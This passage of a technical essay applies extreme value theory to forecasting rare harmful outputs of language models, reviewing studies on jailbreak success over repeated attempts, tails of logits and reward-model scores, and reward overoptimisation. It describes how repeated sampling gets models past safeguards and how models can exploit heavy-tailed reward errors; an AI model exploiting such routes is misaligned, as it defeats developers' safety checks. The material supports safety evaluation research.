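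Hindsight makes this a weaker test of the better methods, because the analysts knew about the event when they built their models. The division into a wet and a dry season was especially open to that criticism, so Sisson and colleagues estimated the number of seasons from the data, and the return period stayed at about 130 years. Hindsight matters much less in judging the Gumbel forecast, which gave a return period of 17.6 million years for an event that happened within about 50 years of the start of the records.

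Sisson and colleagues report a second such surprise, from Lake Managua in Nicaragua, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation. Hurricane Mitch brought about 4,000 million cubic metres of water into the lake in 1998, more than double the previous maximum. The Gumbel fit gives this event a return period of about 820,000 years, while a fit that estimates ξ, at 0.21, gives 916 years. Previous analysts had noticed that the Gumbel law fitted the lake's records poorly, and had deleted the smaller values until the fit looked reasonable.

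A heavier tail is not automatically the safer choice, because protecting against higher forecasts costs money. For San Juan in Puerto Rico, the daily rainfall expected once in 100 years is 232 mm under the Gumbel fit and 416 mm under the Bayesian fit with ξ estimated. Hydrologists told Sisson and colleagues that the levels predicted for even longer periods were physically unrealistic. Sisson and colleagues prefer to keep the estimated ξ and cut the distribution off at the physical maximum, but only where that maximum is definitely known. They think forcing ξ to be negative makes the upper tail too light.

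### Which failures to count

So far a failure has meant a query whose score is above a threshold. When the score is an elicitation probability p, a forecast can also concern the worst query or the number of bad answers. Jones and colleagues forecast quantities of all three kinds:

- The number of queries above a threshold u, n·S(u) on average, counts those that routinely produce the behaviour.
- The worst query has the highest p among the n, which is roughly Q(n). It matters to someone looking for the most effective attack.
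- The expected number of bad outputs is n·E[p] if each query gets one answer, where E[p] is the average of p over all queries. Jones and colleagues report the chance of at least one bad output instead.

The tail beyond the test data always affects the worst query when n is much larger than the number of test queries, and it determines the number of queries above u whenever u lies beyond the test data. But the number of bad outputs may hardly depend on this tail. Suppose we test m queries and know the distribution of p up to the one-in-m level. Only one query in m lies above that level, and its p is at most 1, so these queries add at most n/m bad outputs.

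For example, suppose that 1,000 test queries have an average p of 0.02. A billion deployment queries then produce about 20 million bad outputs, and the unseen tail can add at most another million, or 5%. If the test average is instead 10^(−6), the kinds of query that the test covers produce 1,000 bad outputs and the rest produce up to a million, so the forecast depends on the tail.

Within that limit, the forecast depends on how fast p grows as queries get rarer. A group of queries that is ten times as rare as the previous group contributes more bad outputs only if its p is more than ten times as high. For a power tail, this requires ξ above 1 on the scale of p. Growth this fast has to stop before p reaches 1, and most of the bad outputs come from queries near the point where it stops.

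The earlier pair of measurements, with one query in 100 at 10^(−20) or above and one in 1,000 at 10^(−10) or above, is an extreme case. In a billion queries, the 99.9% with p below 10^(−10) produce less than 0.1 bad outputs between them. Everything else comes from the extrapolation. Two of the assumptions already compared, a straight line in the elicitation score ψ and a straight line in the logit, give the following forecasts:

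| Assumption | Queries with p above 0.5 | One-in-a-billion p | Expected bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in ψ | 9 | 0.70 | about 270 |
| Straight line in the logit | 100,000 | almost exactly 1 | about 102,000 |

The forecasts for the worst query look similar because p cannot exceed 1. The numbers of queries with p above 0.5 differ by a factor of about 11,000, and the numbers of bad outputs by a factor of about 370. On the ψ line, most of the bad outputs come from queries with p below 0.5, which a count of queries above 0.5 would miss.

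Jones and colleagues found a similar difference between the three quantities. They generated queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and compared forecasts from a straight line fitted to the ten highest values of ψ with forecasts from a Gaussian fitted to all of them. Both methods put ψ in the Gumbel domain. For the worst query, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude with the straight line and 2.4 with the Gaussian. For the fraction of queries above a threshold, forecast from 1,000 test queries, the errors were 0.76 and 4.04 orders of magnitude, or factors of about 6 and 11,000. They explain that the Gaussian moderately underestimates the highest probabilities, and that this makes it severely underestimate how often queries cross the threshold.

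For the chance of at least one bad output, also from 1,000 test queries, the errors were 1.3 and 2.5 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues used the straight line only for the top thousandth of the distribution and took the rest from the test data. They found that the chance of at least one bad output can be high even when no single query has a high p. Comparing the errors does not isolate the effect of the tail's shape, because the Gaussian was fitted to typical queries as well as the worst ones. A Gaussian fitted only to the ten highest scores might have done better.

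## Which domain fits the logits and log-probabilities of a neural network?

Strictly speaking, no domain fits. A language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so only finitely many prompts exist, and a token's logit can take only finitely many values. The highest of these values has positive probability, so the distribution belongs to no domain of attraction.

The number of prompts is so large that this hardly matters. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested models with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows more than 10^154 prompts of 33 tokens. Unless a few prompts make up a noticeable share of the traffic, a smooth curve can approximate S(x) down to probabilities far below one in a billion. The domain to use is the one whose tail formula fits that curve over the range a forecast needs.

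Which domain fits also depends on the prompts. Eshra and colleagues, for example, generate their prompts through the token embeddings of a second model, and using a different second model could change the tail of the tested model's scores.

### A ceiling on every logit

Most language models normalise their final activation vector before they compute logits. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's d coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. The coordinates of the resulting vector v have a mean square of 1, so its length |v| is √d. In the models that Parulekar and Liu study, the logit of token t is the inner product of v with a vector of output weights, w_t. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

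z_t = v·w_t ≤ |v|·|w_t| = √d·|w_t|.

If the model also rescales v by learned factors, we can absorb them into w_t, and a learned shift only adds a constant. Similarly, the target's margin over another token j is at most √d·|w_t − w_j|. Because the logit and the margin are both bounded above in such a model, neither can be in the Fréchet domain.

The ceiling may still be too remote to affect a forecast. Suppose d = 512. The coordinates of v sum to zero, so v lies in a 511-dimensional space. Suppose also that v is equally likely to point in any direction in that space. The logit divided by its ceiling is the cosine C of an angle, and (1 + C)/2 has a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 255, so the logit is in the reversed Weibull domain with ξ = −1/255. But the ceiling is 22.6 standard deviations above the mean, while the level exceeded with probability one in a billion is 5.9 standard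 deviations above it, compared with 6.0 for a Gaussian. Real activations favour some directions over others, so these figures only illustrate how far away a ceiling can be.

Some models have a second upper bound. Gemma 2, an open model that Google released in 2024, replaces each final logit z with 30·tanh(z/30), which keeps it below 30. By the change-of-scale formula, a Gaussian logit stays in the Gumbel domain, but a logit with an exponential tail of rate λ moves into the reversed Weibull domain, with ξ = −1/(15λ).

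### Networks with random weights

The theoretical case for the Gumbel domain comes from networks with random weights. If the input is fixed and every weight is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, a unit in the first layer is exactly Gaussian because it is a weighted sum of the inputs. A unit in a later layer is the sum of w_i·h_i, where the h_i are the previous layer's outputs. Given those outputs, the unit is Gaussian with variance proportional to the sum of the h_i².

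If the layer is very wide and the weights are scaled down accordingly, this variance hardly changes from one draw to the next, and the unit is again close to Gaussian. *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues, 2018) credits Neal with this limit for one hidden layer, and Matthews, Lee and their colleagues with extending it to deep networks.

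In a layer of finite width the variance does fluctuate, which makes the tail heavier. Vladimirova and colleagues prove that a unit U in hidden layer ℓ satisfies, after a change of scale,

P(|U| ≥ x) ≤ a·exp(−x^(2/ℓ)) for some constant a,

and that no exponent larger than 2/ℓ would work. The activation function must grow linearly in at least one direction and no faster than linearly in either, as the common choice max(0, x) does. A bounded function such as tanh gives bounded units instead.

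A network with one unit per layer shows where the exponent 2/ℓ comes from. Without activation functions, its output is the input multiplied by ℓ independent Gaussian weights. The most likely way for this product to reach a high level x is for each weight to reach about x^(1/ℓ), which has a probability of roughly exp(−ℓ·x^(2/ℓ)/2).

An upper bound alone does not settle the domain. The earlier example exp(−x − sin x) never exceeds e·e^(−x), yet it belongs to no domain. Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021), in *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property*, later described the tails more precisely and again found them heavier in deeper layers. If the tail is exactly exp(−x^(2/ℓ)), the unit has an ordinary Weibull tail with k = 2/ℓ, and ξ = 0 at every depth. Its local shape at the one-in-n level is (ℓ/2 − 1)/log n:

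| Layer ℓ | r′ at one in a million | r′ at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 1.09 | 0.72 |

At one in a million, the tenth layer already looks heavier than a Student-t with four degrees of freedom.

Layer normalisation before the output removes this effect from the logits. Given v, a logit with random output weights is Gaussian with variance proportional to |v|², and layer normalisation fixes |v|² at d. So if the output weights are independent of the earlier ones, the logit is exactly Gaussian at any depth. Vladimirova and colleagues remark that normalisation has no influence on tail behaviour, because it consists of elementary operations that preserve the tail. That is true of division by a fixed number, but layer normalisation divides by a number that grows with the activations.

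Logits can fall in the Fréchet domain only if the weights or inputs have heavy tails. If each weight has a power tail x^(−α), a very large weighted sum is usually due to one enormous weight, so the sum has the same power tail and ξ = 1/α. Neal's work on wide networks includes a limit of this type, the α-stable process. Heavy-tailed inputs can have the same effect. In a network with activation max(0, x) and no bias terms, doubling the input doubles the value of every unit, so a power tail in the size of the input carries over to the output.

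Neither mechanism gives a trained language model's logits a power tail. The weights are fixed once training ends, however irregular they are. The inputs are vectors from a finite table, and the final normalisation removes their scale.

### After training

Results about random networks describe many networks given one input, whereas a failure forecast concerns one network given many inputs. Even in a very wide random network, different prompts can have logits with different variances, and pooling the logits across prompts gives a mixture of Gaussians. Training also makes the weights depend on each other. The theory is therefore a starting point for trained models, but it proves little about them.

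Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, measured the logits that trained models assign to all possible next tokens at one point in a text. They found that the r-th highest logit is close to μ − α·log r. The number of tokens with a logit above z is then about e^((μ − z)/α), which is an exponential tail. In models from four families, run on text from ten books, this formula explained over 99% of the variation among the 2,000 highest logits. In the Pythia models, α was about 0.2 before training and about 1.4 to 1.7 after it.

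The good fit is weak evidence for an exponential tail, since random Gaussian numbers fit the line about as well (99%) and exponential ones slightly worse (97%). Half of the 2,000 points lie between ranks 1,000 and 2,000, so the fit depends mostly on tokens well below the top. A curve of the form a·r^(−b) + c fitted slightly better in one Llama model. This curve is the quantile formula of a generalised Pareto tail with ξ = b, and the straight line is its limit as b approaches 0. Both fits describe many tokens after one prompt, whereas a forecast concerns one token across many prompts.

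*Out-of-Vocabulary Sampling Boosts Speculative Decoding* (2025) plots the quantiles of observed logits against those of a fitted Gaussian, finds heavier tails, and concludes that a Student-t is closer. But a mixture of Gaussians with different variances would also produce heavier tails than the fitted Gaussian, and if the variances have an upper limit, the mixture has a lighter tail than any power law.

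A transformation can also give internal activations a power tail. *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails* (2025) describes one that makes the embeddings of BERT, an older language model, regularly varying even when the original embeddings are not. Classifiers trained on the transformed embeddings did better on extreme inputs, but the tail index comes from the transformation.

### Testing a Gaussian assumption on rare outputs

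Wu and Hilton introduced the problem of estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models, and were the first to test a Gaussian assumption about logits on such outputs. They used transformers with one, two and four layers that always output the token with the highest logit. Each prompt consisted of tokens drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or English words.

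For each model and distribution, they chose up to 256 target tokens with output probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5). They estimated these probabilities from about 4.3 billion random prompts, although a token at the lower limit would appear only about four times. Each estimation method had a budget of about 65,536 model calls, usually too few for a target token to appear even once.

Two of Wu and Hilton's methods extrapolate from ordinary prompts. One of them, Gaussian logit difference, subtracts the highest logit from the target's logit on each prompt and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of this difference. It then uses a Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation to estimate the probability that the difference reaches zero. In practice, Wu and Hilton used the formula exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c and fitted its four constants to the known probabilities of other target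 tokens, which would not be available in a real forecast.

Quadratic logit decomposition makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It splits each final activation into a component along a direction that favours the target and a remainder uncorrelated with it. Combining every component with every remainder turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the fraction of these that produce the target. The method assumes the two parts are independent.

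The other two methods use importance sampling and require no assumption about the tail. They draw prompts from a distribution that makes the target more likely, then weight each success by the ratio of its prompt's probability under the original distribution to its probability under the new one. One method chooses the tokens of a prompt independently, using gradients to find tokens that raise the target's logit. The other takes a random walk through the space of prompts, so it can find combinations of tokens that work only together.

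The table converts their average squared errors in log-probability into typical factors by which an estimate was too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
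| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The Gaussian method did hardly better than a constant, and sampling error cannot explain its poor performance. If the logit differences were Gaussian, the errors in estimating μ and σ from 65,536 prompts would typically change an estimate of 10^(−9) by about 10%. The differences must therefore depart from a Gaussian, and in different ways for different tokens, because the fitted constants would have corrected much of a departure that all tokens shared. This is strong evidence against extrapolating a Gaussian from typical prompts. The differences could still be in the Gumbel domain, because many distributions in that domain are far from Gaussian in the middle.

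Quadratic logit decomposition improved with more samples but levelled off at a lower accuracy than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton attribute this to the independence assumption. Parulekar and Liu later found that the method overestimates probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. Large values of the two parts must therefore coincide less often in real activations than independence implies. Normalisation may contribute to this, because when a vector's length is fixed, a large component in one direction limits the size of the others.

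Parulekar and Liu's own method works on activations before normalisation. It raises the target's margin in stages and multiplies the conditional probabilities of passing from each stage to the next. It generates new activations from an assumed distribution. When they tuned the method, Gaussian distributions gave a median loss 5.12 times that of matching Student-t distributions. The Student-t was still inadequate for some targets, especially with hexadecimal prompts. Parulekar and Liu attribute the severe underestimates on those prompts to a mismatch in the tail.

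This is good evidence that the raw activations of these small models have heavier tails than a Gaussian, but it doesn't follow that the logits do. As one coordinate of the raw activation becomes very large, the normalised vector approaches a fixed direction, and each logit tends to a finite value.

### Log-probabilities as sums over tokens

If the log-probabilities of an output's T tokens are roughly independent and T is large, their sum is approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem, but only within a few standard deviations of its mean.

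Suppose the negative log-probabilities of the tokens are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1. Their total over 100 tokens then has a gamma distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10.

| Minus the log-probability of the output | Gaussian estimate | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Above 110 | 0.159 | 0.158 |
| Above 160 | 10^(−9) | 1.4 × 10^(−7) |
| Below 40 | 10^(−9) | 1.2 × 10^(−15) |

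The Gaussian fits almost perfectly one standard deviation from the mean. Six standard deviations out, it underestimates the frequency of very improbable outputs by a factor of 140 and overestimates that of very probable ones by a factor of almost a million.

The two ends of the distribution also belong to different domains. Very improbable outputs follow the upper tail of the gamma distribution, which is in the Gumbel domain. At the other end, the log-probability cannot exceed zero, and the probability that it is within a small distance h of zero is about h^100/100!, so this end is in the reversed Weibull domain with ξ = −1/100. In general, if the log-probability of a single token is within h of zero with probability roughly proportional to h^a, then for T independent tokens the probability is roughly proportional to h^(aT), and ξ = −1/(aT). For long outputs, ξ is close to zero at both ends,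 but the Gaussian estimate is still badly wrong at both.

Real tokens are not independent. Suppose that each token's log-probability is an amount A, shared by the whole output, plus independent noise. The sum over T tokens is then T·A plus noise that grows only like √T, so for large T the sum's distribution has the shape of A's distribution. A can dominate even if the correlation is weak. With a correlation of 0.1 between the log-probabilities of any two tokens, A accounts for 92% of the variance of a 100-token sum.

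When a tester scores queries by the log-probability of one particular harmful answer, many of the token log-probabilities probably rise together, because a query that makes the model likely to begin the answer may also make it likely to continue it.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) measured the log-probabilities of complete outputs far into the tails. They studied 100-token continuations of one prompt about a rhinoceros, using TinyStories-8M, a model that writes children's stories. Besides sampling 4.2 million continuations directly, they ran a random search that repeatedly rewrote the end of a continuation and favoured extreme log-probabilities. They then reweighted the results to recover the model's own distribution, which let them estimate probability densities orders of magnitude below what direct sampling could reach.

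They describe the distribution as strongly non-Gaussian and attribute this to correlations between successive tokens, which make rare outcomes more likely. Some of their estimates far into the tails changed by almost 100% when they doubled the length of the search, so only the order of magnitude is reliable there.

Such correlations can arise when text repeats itself. In the same study, Dorman and colleagues searched for text that is hard to read and found a continuation that repeated the syllable "ru" more than 50 times. The model gave text of this kind a high probability. Once a loop has started, each further repetition is likely, so the log-probabilities of successive tokens are all close to zero.

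Their distribution covers many outputs for one prompt, but counting dangerous queries requires the distribution over prompts. They also do not estimate ξ, and strong non-Gaussianity does not identify the domain, because it can occur in any of the three.

Fixing the length at 100 tokens excludes another possible source of heavy tails, variation in length. If the length has a power tail and each token lowers the log-probability by about the same amount on average, then the negative log-probability has a power tail with the same ξ. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) reports experiments with 100 answers to each of ten prompts per setting. For some prompts, the longest answers were so much longer than the median that the paper describes the lengths as consistent with a heavy tail. A hundred answers are too few to establish a power law, and any limit on output length cuts the tail off. Because long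 answers have very low log-probabilities, this tail matters only if low values count as risky.

### What to assume in a forecast

The Gumbel domain is the best working assumption for logits. The Fréchet domain is impossible in a model that normalises its final activations, and a reversed Weibull tail with a distant upper limit would give nearly the same forecasts as a Gumbel tail. Confidence in this assumption is only moderate because none of these studies estimates ξ for a logit across prompts, and the tests on rare outputs used random tokens as prompts and models with at most four layers. Natural prompts come in many kinds, and a mixture could have a clearly positive local shape over the range that a forecast covers, which is another reason to estimate the local shape from the highest scores instead of fixing it at zero.

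The log-probability of a given output across queries cannot exceed zero, so the Fréchet domain is impossible here too. A ξ at or slightly below zero is most plausible, but confidence is low because the argument relies on nearly independent tokens. An influence shared across tokens could give the sum of their log-probabilities almost any shape below zero. For very low log-probabilities, a positive local shape parameter is more plausible if outputs vary in length, also with low confidence.

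## Which domain fits classifier scores, judge scores and bounded probabilities?

A score with an upper bound can't be in the Fréchet domain, but it could be in the Gumbel domain, the reversed Weibull domain or neither. Scores on a coarse grid belong to no domain. The little evidence available suggests that reward-model scores are roughly Gaussian, which would put them in the Gumbel domain. Elicitation probabilities are in the reversed Weibull domain if they follow a beta distribution. However, most of the evidence for that distribution comes from queries that almost never fail, while the domain depends on the queries that fail most often.

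### Weibull fits in recognition systems

Recognition systems, such as face matchers, give each candidate match a score. In *Meta-Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2010) used extreme value theory to predict from these scores whether each result was right. They built their predictor on the Weibull distribution.

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) adapted the idea to neural networks. An image classifier has to pick one of its known classes even when an image belongs to none of them. For each class, the paper's method, OpenMax, averages the activations just before the final probabilities over the correctly classified training images. It then fits a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances between these images and the average. When a new image lies implausibly far from a class's average, OpenMax moves part of that class's score to an extra class for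 unknown images.

The fitted survival function is exp(−((x − τ)/λ)^κ), where x is the distance and τ, λ and κ are constants. This is the ordinary Weibull distribution, not the reversed one, so it has no upper limit even if the distances do. The 20 largest distances in one sample are also not 20 separate maxima. Extreme value theory approximates them with a generalised Pareto distribution, which matches a Weibull distribution only when κ = 1.

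OpenMax still classified 3,450 more of the 80,000 test images correctly than the best threshold on the ordinary probabilities did. Of those 80,000 images, 30,000 were unrecognisable or from unknown classes. This result supports measuring distances but is weak evidence for the Weibull shape, because Bendale and Boult chose the number 20 for its effect on performance, and another steadily rising curve might have worked as well.

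Bendale and Boult also rejected a direct fit to the final probabilities because, they said, the last layer renormalises them to follow a logistic distribution. But the last layer only applies a logistic-type function, and the distribution of its output depends on the logits. If a two-way logit did follow the standard logistic distribution, its probability would be uniform, which is an easy case for extreme value theory.

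*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) dropped the Weibull calibration that *MetaMax* (2022) had kept. Its method, SPADE, rejects an image that lies too far from the training images of its predicted class. For each class, SPADE fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the distances above a threshold and estimates ξ by maximum likelihood. It rescales every activation vector to length 1, so no distance can exceed 2, but it does not use this limit to fix the sign of ξ.

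### CLEVER and the ceiling on a gradient

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) explicitly used an upper bound to study how much an image must change before a classifier changes its answer. Let g be the network's output for the chosen class minus its output for a rival class, and let L be the largest gradient norm of g in the region around the image. Since g falls by at most L per unit of distance there, no change smaller than g/L can put the rival ahead.

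CLEVER computes the gradient norm at 1,024 random points near the image and keeps the largest. It repeats this 500 times, fits a reversed Weibull law to the 500 maxima, and uses the fitted endpoint as L.

Even when each gradient norm is bounded, the limiting law of the maximum can be the Gumbel, which has no finite endpoint. This happens with probabilities computed from Gaussian logits. The bound therefore doesn't establish Weng and colleagues' claim that the limit must be the reversed Weibull, the only extreme value law with a finite upper endpoint.

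For many networks, the gradient has no extreme-value limit. A network with the activation function max(0, x) is usually piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant on each piece and takes only finitely many values. A smooth curve may still be a good approximation, as with the logits of a language model, but the gradient's upper bound does not determine which curve.

The reversed Weibull domain is plausible for a smooth network, but ξ would be almost zero. Suppose the gradient norm peaks at L at one point inside the region and falls off quadratically around it. The points with a norm within h of L fill a small ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √h in each of the d input dimensions. Its volume is proportional to h^(d/2), so ξ = −2/d. For the 784-pixel images of handwritten digits that Weng and colleagues used, ξ is −0.0026. For their largest images, with 150,528 input values, it is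 −0.00001. Random sampling has almost no chance of getting close to L in so many dimensions.

Weng and colleagues support the reversed Weibull law by reporting that a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test failed to reject it for nearly all images. This test measures the largest gap between the observed and fitted distribution functions, and with 500 maxima it normally rejects only gaps above about 0.06. Fitting the law to the same maxima makes rejection rarer still. A reversed Weibull law with ξ = −0.05 has an endpoint 20 scale units above its centre and a Gumbel law has no endpoint, but their distribution functions never differ by more than about 0.01. The test therefore could not tell these laws apart, and the endpoint is the only part of the fit that CLEVER uses.

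A valid lower bound cannot exceed the size of any change that fools the network. Weng and colleagues checked this on 100 images for each of three large networks. When they measured changes by Euclidean length, with the strongest attack and the hardest target class, the CLEVER score was too high for 25% of images on Inception-v3 and 4% on each of the other two. It was never too high when they instead used the largest change to any input value. They note that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small. Still, each of these errors means the fitted endpoint was below the true L.

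Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a case where CLEVER's error can be arbitrarily large. He took a fragile network and rounded its inputs to a fixed set of levels. The output is then constant between jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust, although it is about as fragile as before. CLEVER assumes that g has no jumps, but replacing each jump with a very narrow, steep ramp satisfies that assumption and hardly changes the result. If the ramps fill a billionth of the region, CLEVER's 512,000 samples will almost certainly miss them.

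In extreme value theory terms, the gradient norms are a mixture whose rarest component has the highest endpoint. Fitting the common component cannot reveal that endpoint. Goodfellow adds that ordinary computer rounding can have the same effect without warning, and that an estimated bound is not guaranteed to hold.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, responded by replacing the troublesome input step with a differentiable approximation when computing gradients. This handles rounding the tester knows about but does not help with the silent failures.

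### Reward-model scores

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers, and developers train the language model to raise the score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when errors in the reward have a heavy upper tail.

Training usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's outputs depart from the original model's. Suppose that training raises the probability of a reward above some high level t from S(t) to c/t. The average reward then rises by at least about c, and the KL divergence is about

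(c/t)·log((c/t)/S(t)).

If S is a power law, −log S(t) grows only like log t, and the penalty per unit of reward tends to zero as t increases. The model can then gain any amount of reward with almost no penalty, and if the high rewards are errors, its answers need not improve. If S is exponential with rate λ, the penalty per unit of reward tends to cλ, so the model is still penalized for seeking higher reward.

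Kwa and colleagues call a tail heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential. The Gumbel domain contains both heavy and light tails under this definition, so showing that rewards are in the domain would not rule out the problem. For example, a lognormal reward is in the Gumbel domain, but −log S(t) grows like (log t)², so the penalty still tends to zero.

They measured the upper tails of two open reward models:

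| Reward model | Texts scored | Upper tail |
|---|---|---|
| Based on Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 sequences of random tokens | roughly Gaussian |
| Starling 7B | 30,000 sequences of random tokens | heavier than Gaussian, otherwise unclear |
| Starling 7B | 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat | roughly Gaussian, lighter than exponential |

For the unclear case, the Hill estimator gave a ξ of about 0.20 at the high end. It averages log(x/t) over the scores x above a threshold t, so it is always positive, even for tails with ξ = 0. For the top 1% of exponential scores, it would give about 0.18. The estimate also changes if we add a constant to every score, which is awkward for a reward model trained on comparisons between answers, since comparisons do not fix a zero point. Kwa and colleagues consider the result compatible with a light tail.

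They also ran a directed search for token sequences with a high Starling reward. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340, which is too low for it to add anything to the visible tail.

The Gumbel domain, with a slightly negative local shape like the Gaussian's, is the best working assumption for rewards on ordinary text. Kwa and colleagues point out that every reward is bounded if the set of inputs is finite, but as with logits, the bound may be far above any score that matters. Confidence in this assumption should be low, because the 16,000 texts come from one language model and are too few to reveal scores rarer than about one in 16,000. Kwa and colleagues think a roughly Gaussian reward strongly suggests that its errors are light-tailed, but it does not prove it.

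### Scores on a grid

Angell and colleagues grade harmful answers with a five-grade judge, whose scores have no domain of attraction if any answers get the top grade. The same is true of the judge in their tests of flattery and fabrication, which marks each answer from 0 to 100.

This is harmless when the test contains failures, because the share of answers at or above 0.75 can be measured directly, but it becomes a problem when there are none. Suppose that, of 1,000 answers, 900 are graded 0, 90 are graded 0.25 and 10 are graded 0.5. The counts fall by a factor of about ten at each step, which suggests that one answer in 1,000 would be graded 0.75. But the equal spacing of the grades is a convention, so an answer that deserves 0.75 may differ in kind from one that deserves 0.5, and three occupied grades are too few to check the pattern.

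An elicitation probability estimated from 100 sampled answers is also always a multiple of 0.01. If a query's true probability is 0.001, the estimate is exactly zero 90% of the time, and its logit, log-probability and elicitation score ψ are then all minus infinity.

Sampling noise distorts the top of the distribution too. If 10,000 queries all had a true probability of 0.01 and each was estimated from 100 samples, the highest estimate would be 0.06 or 0.07 in about nine cases out of ten. A tail fitted to the highest estimates would reflect only sampling noise, because the true probabilities are all equal.

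Angell and colleagues reduce the problem by importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful answers more often, then reweight them. The estimates match those from ordinary sampling but require 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They are no longer multiples of 0.01, and some are below 10^(−11). But a few very large weights can dominate an estimate, so estimation errors may add their own tail to the distribution.

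### Repeated attempts and the lower end of the beta

The beta distribution is a natural model for elicitation probabilities because it covers the interval from 0 to 1 and has a separate parameter for each end. Suppose that p has a beta distribution with parameters a and b across queries. A query stays safe through k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaging over the beta distribution gives the share of queries that are still safe:

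Γ(a + b)·Γ(b + k)/(Γ(b)·Γ(a + b + k)) ≈ (Γ(a + b)/Γ(b))·k^(−a) for large k.

The exponent comes from the lower end of the distribution. Queries that survive k attempts mostly have p below about 1/k, and for large k the share of queries with p that low is proportional to (1/k)^a. The worst of n queries depends on the upper end, where ξ = −1/b.

| a | b | Still safe after 100 attempts | Still safe after 10,000 attempts | One-in-a-million p |
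|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 21% | 2.2% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.27% | 0.00003% | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 58% | 7.0% | 0.21 |

Raising *a* from 0.5 to 2 makes survivors extremely rare and hardly affects the worst query. Raising *b* from 5 to 50 makes the worst query much safer. It also roughly triples the number of survivors, but that number still declines at nearly the same rate.

For a single query, the number of attempts up to the first failure has a geometric distribution, which belongs to no domain of attraction. Across all queries, the survival function of this number falls like k^(−a), so the number is in the Fréchet domain with ξ = 1/a. If a is 1 or less, the average number of attempts is infinite.

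*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses this mechanism to explain results from earlier studies, in which models tried each mathematics problem many times or researchers tried many times to get a model past its safeguards. In both settings, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts, although it falls exponentially on any single problem. When few problems remain unsolved, this quantity nearly equals the unsolved share, so the beta model gives the same power law.

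Schaeffer and colleagues prove that any density close to C·p^(a − 1) near zero, not only a beta density, leads to the power law C·Γ(a)·k^(−a). They also prove the converse under mild regularity conditions. The power law is therefore evidence about the density near zero, but not at the upper end.

They checked the explanation on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts. For most models, the estimated success probabilities had the predicted power-law shape near zero. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every prompt succeeded within the sampling budget, so none had p close to 0, and the unsolved share fell faster than any power law. The same must happen with any finite set of prompts with positive p, once k is well above 1/p for the hardest prompt.

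Schaeffer and colleagues forecast the exponent by fitting a distribution to the number of successes on each problem. A problem with no successes in m samples counts as having p somewhere below 1/m, which avoids the infinite scores that a zero would cause. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method reduced the relative error about tenfold compared with fitting a line to the success curve. On the real data, the two methods broadly agreed when they used all the samples.

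### What these fits leave open at the upper end

Schaeffer and colleagues got good fits only after adding a maximum for p below 1, often around 0.01 or 0.1. Taken literally, such a fit implies that p is in the reversed Weibull domain and that no query will have p above 0.5, however large the deployment. But samples of 128 or 159 prompts contain no information about the one-in-a-million query, and the largest observed p is a poor estimate of the largest possible p.

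An unscaled beta has a similar weakness. With a = 0.5 and b = 50, the chance that p exceeds 0.5 is about 10^(−16). Suppose that one query in 10,000 is of another kind, for which p is uniform between 0 and 1. The average p rises by only half a per cent, and a test of 1,000 queries will probably include none of the new kind. Yet a billion queries will include about 50,000 with p above 0.5, and the new kind changes ξ from −0.02 to −1.

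So it is reasonable to assume the reversed Weibull domain for elicitation probabilities, but a beta fitted to all the queries does not give a reliable ξ. Estimating b from only the highest values of p amounts to fitting the straight line in ψ that Jones and colleagues use. If the logit has a Gaussian tail, p is in the Gumbel domain and no value of b is correct.

### Ten thousand answers to each query

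Angell and colleagues measured how much repeated attempts matter by putting 313 harmful queries to five models, without wording designed to get past the safeguards. The table compares 10,000 randomly sampled answers per query with the single answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable token.

| Model | Harmful single answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of queries | 99.5% |
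| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
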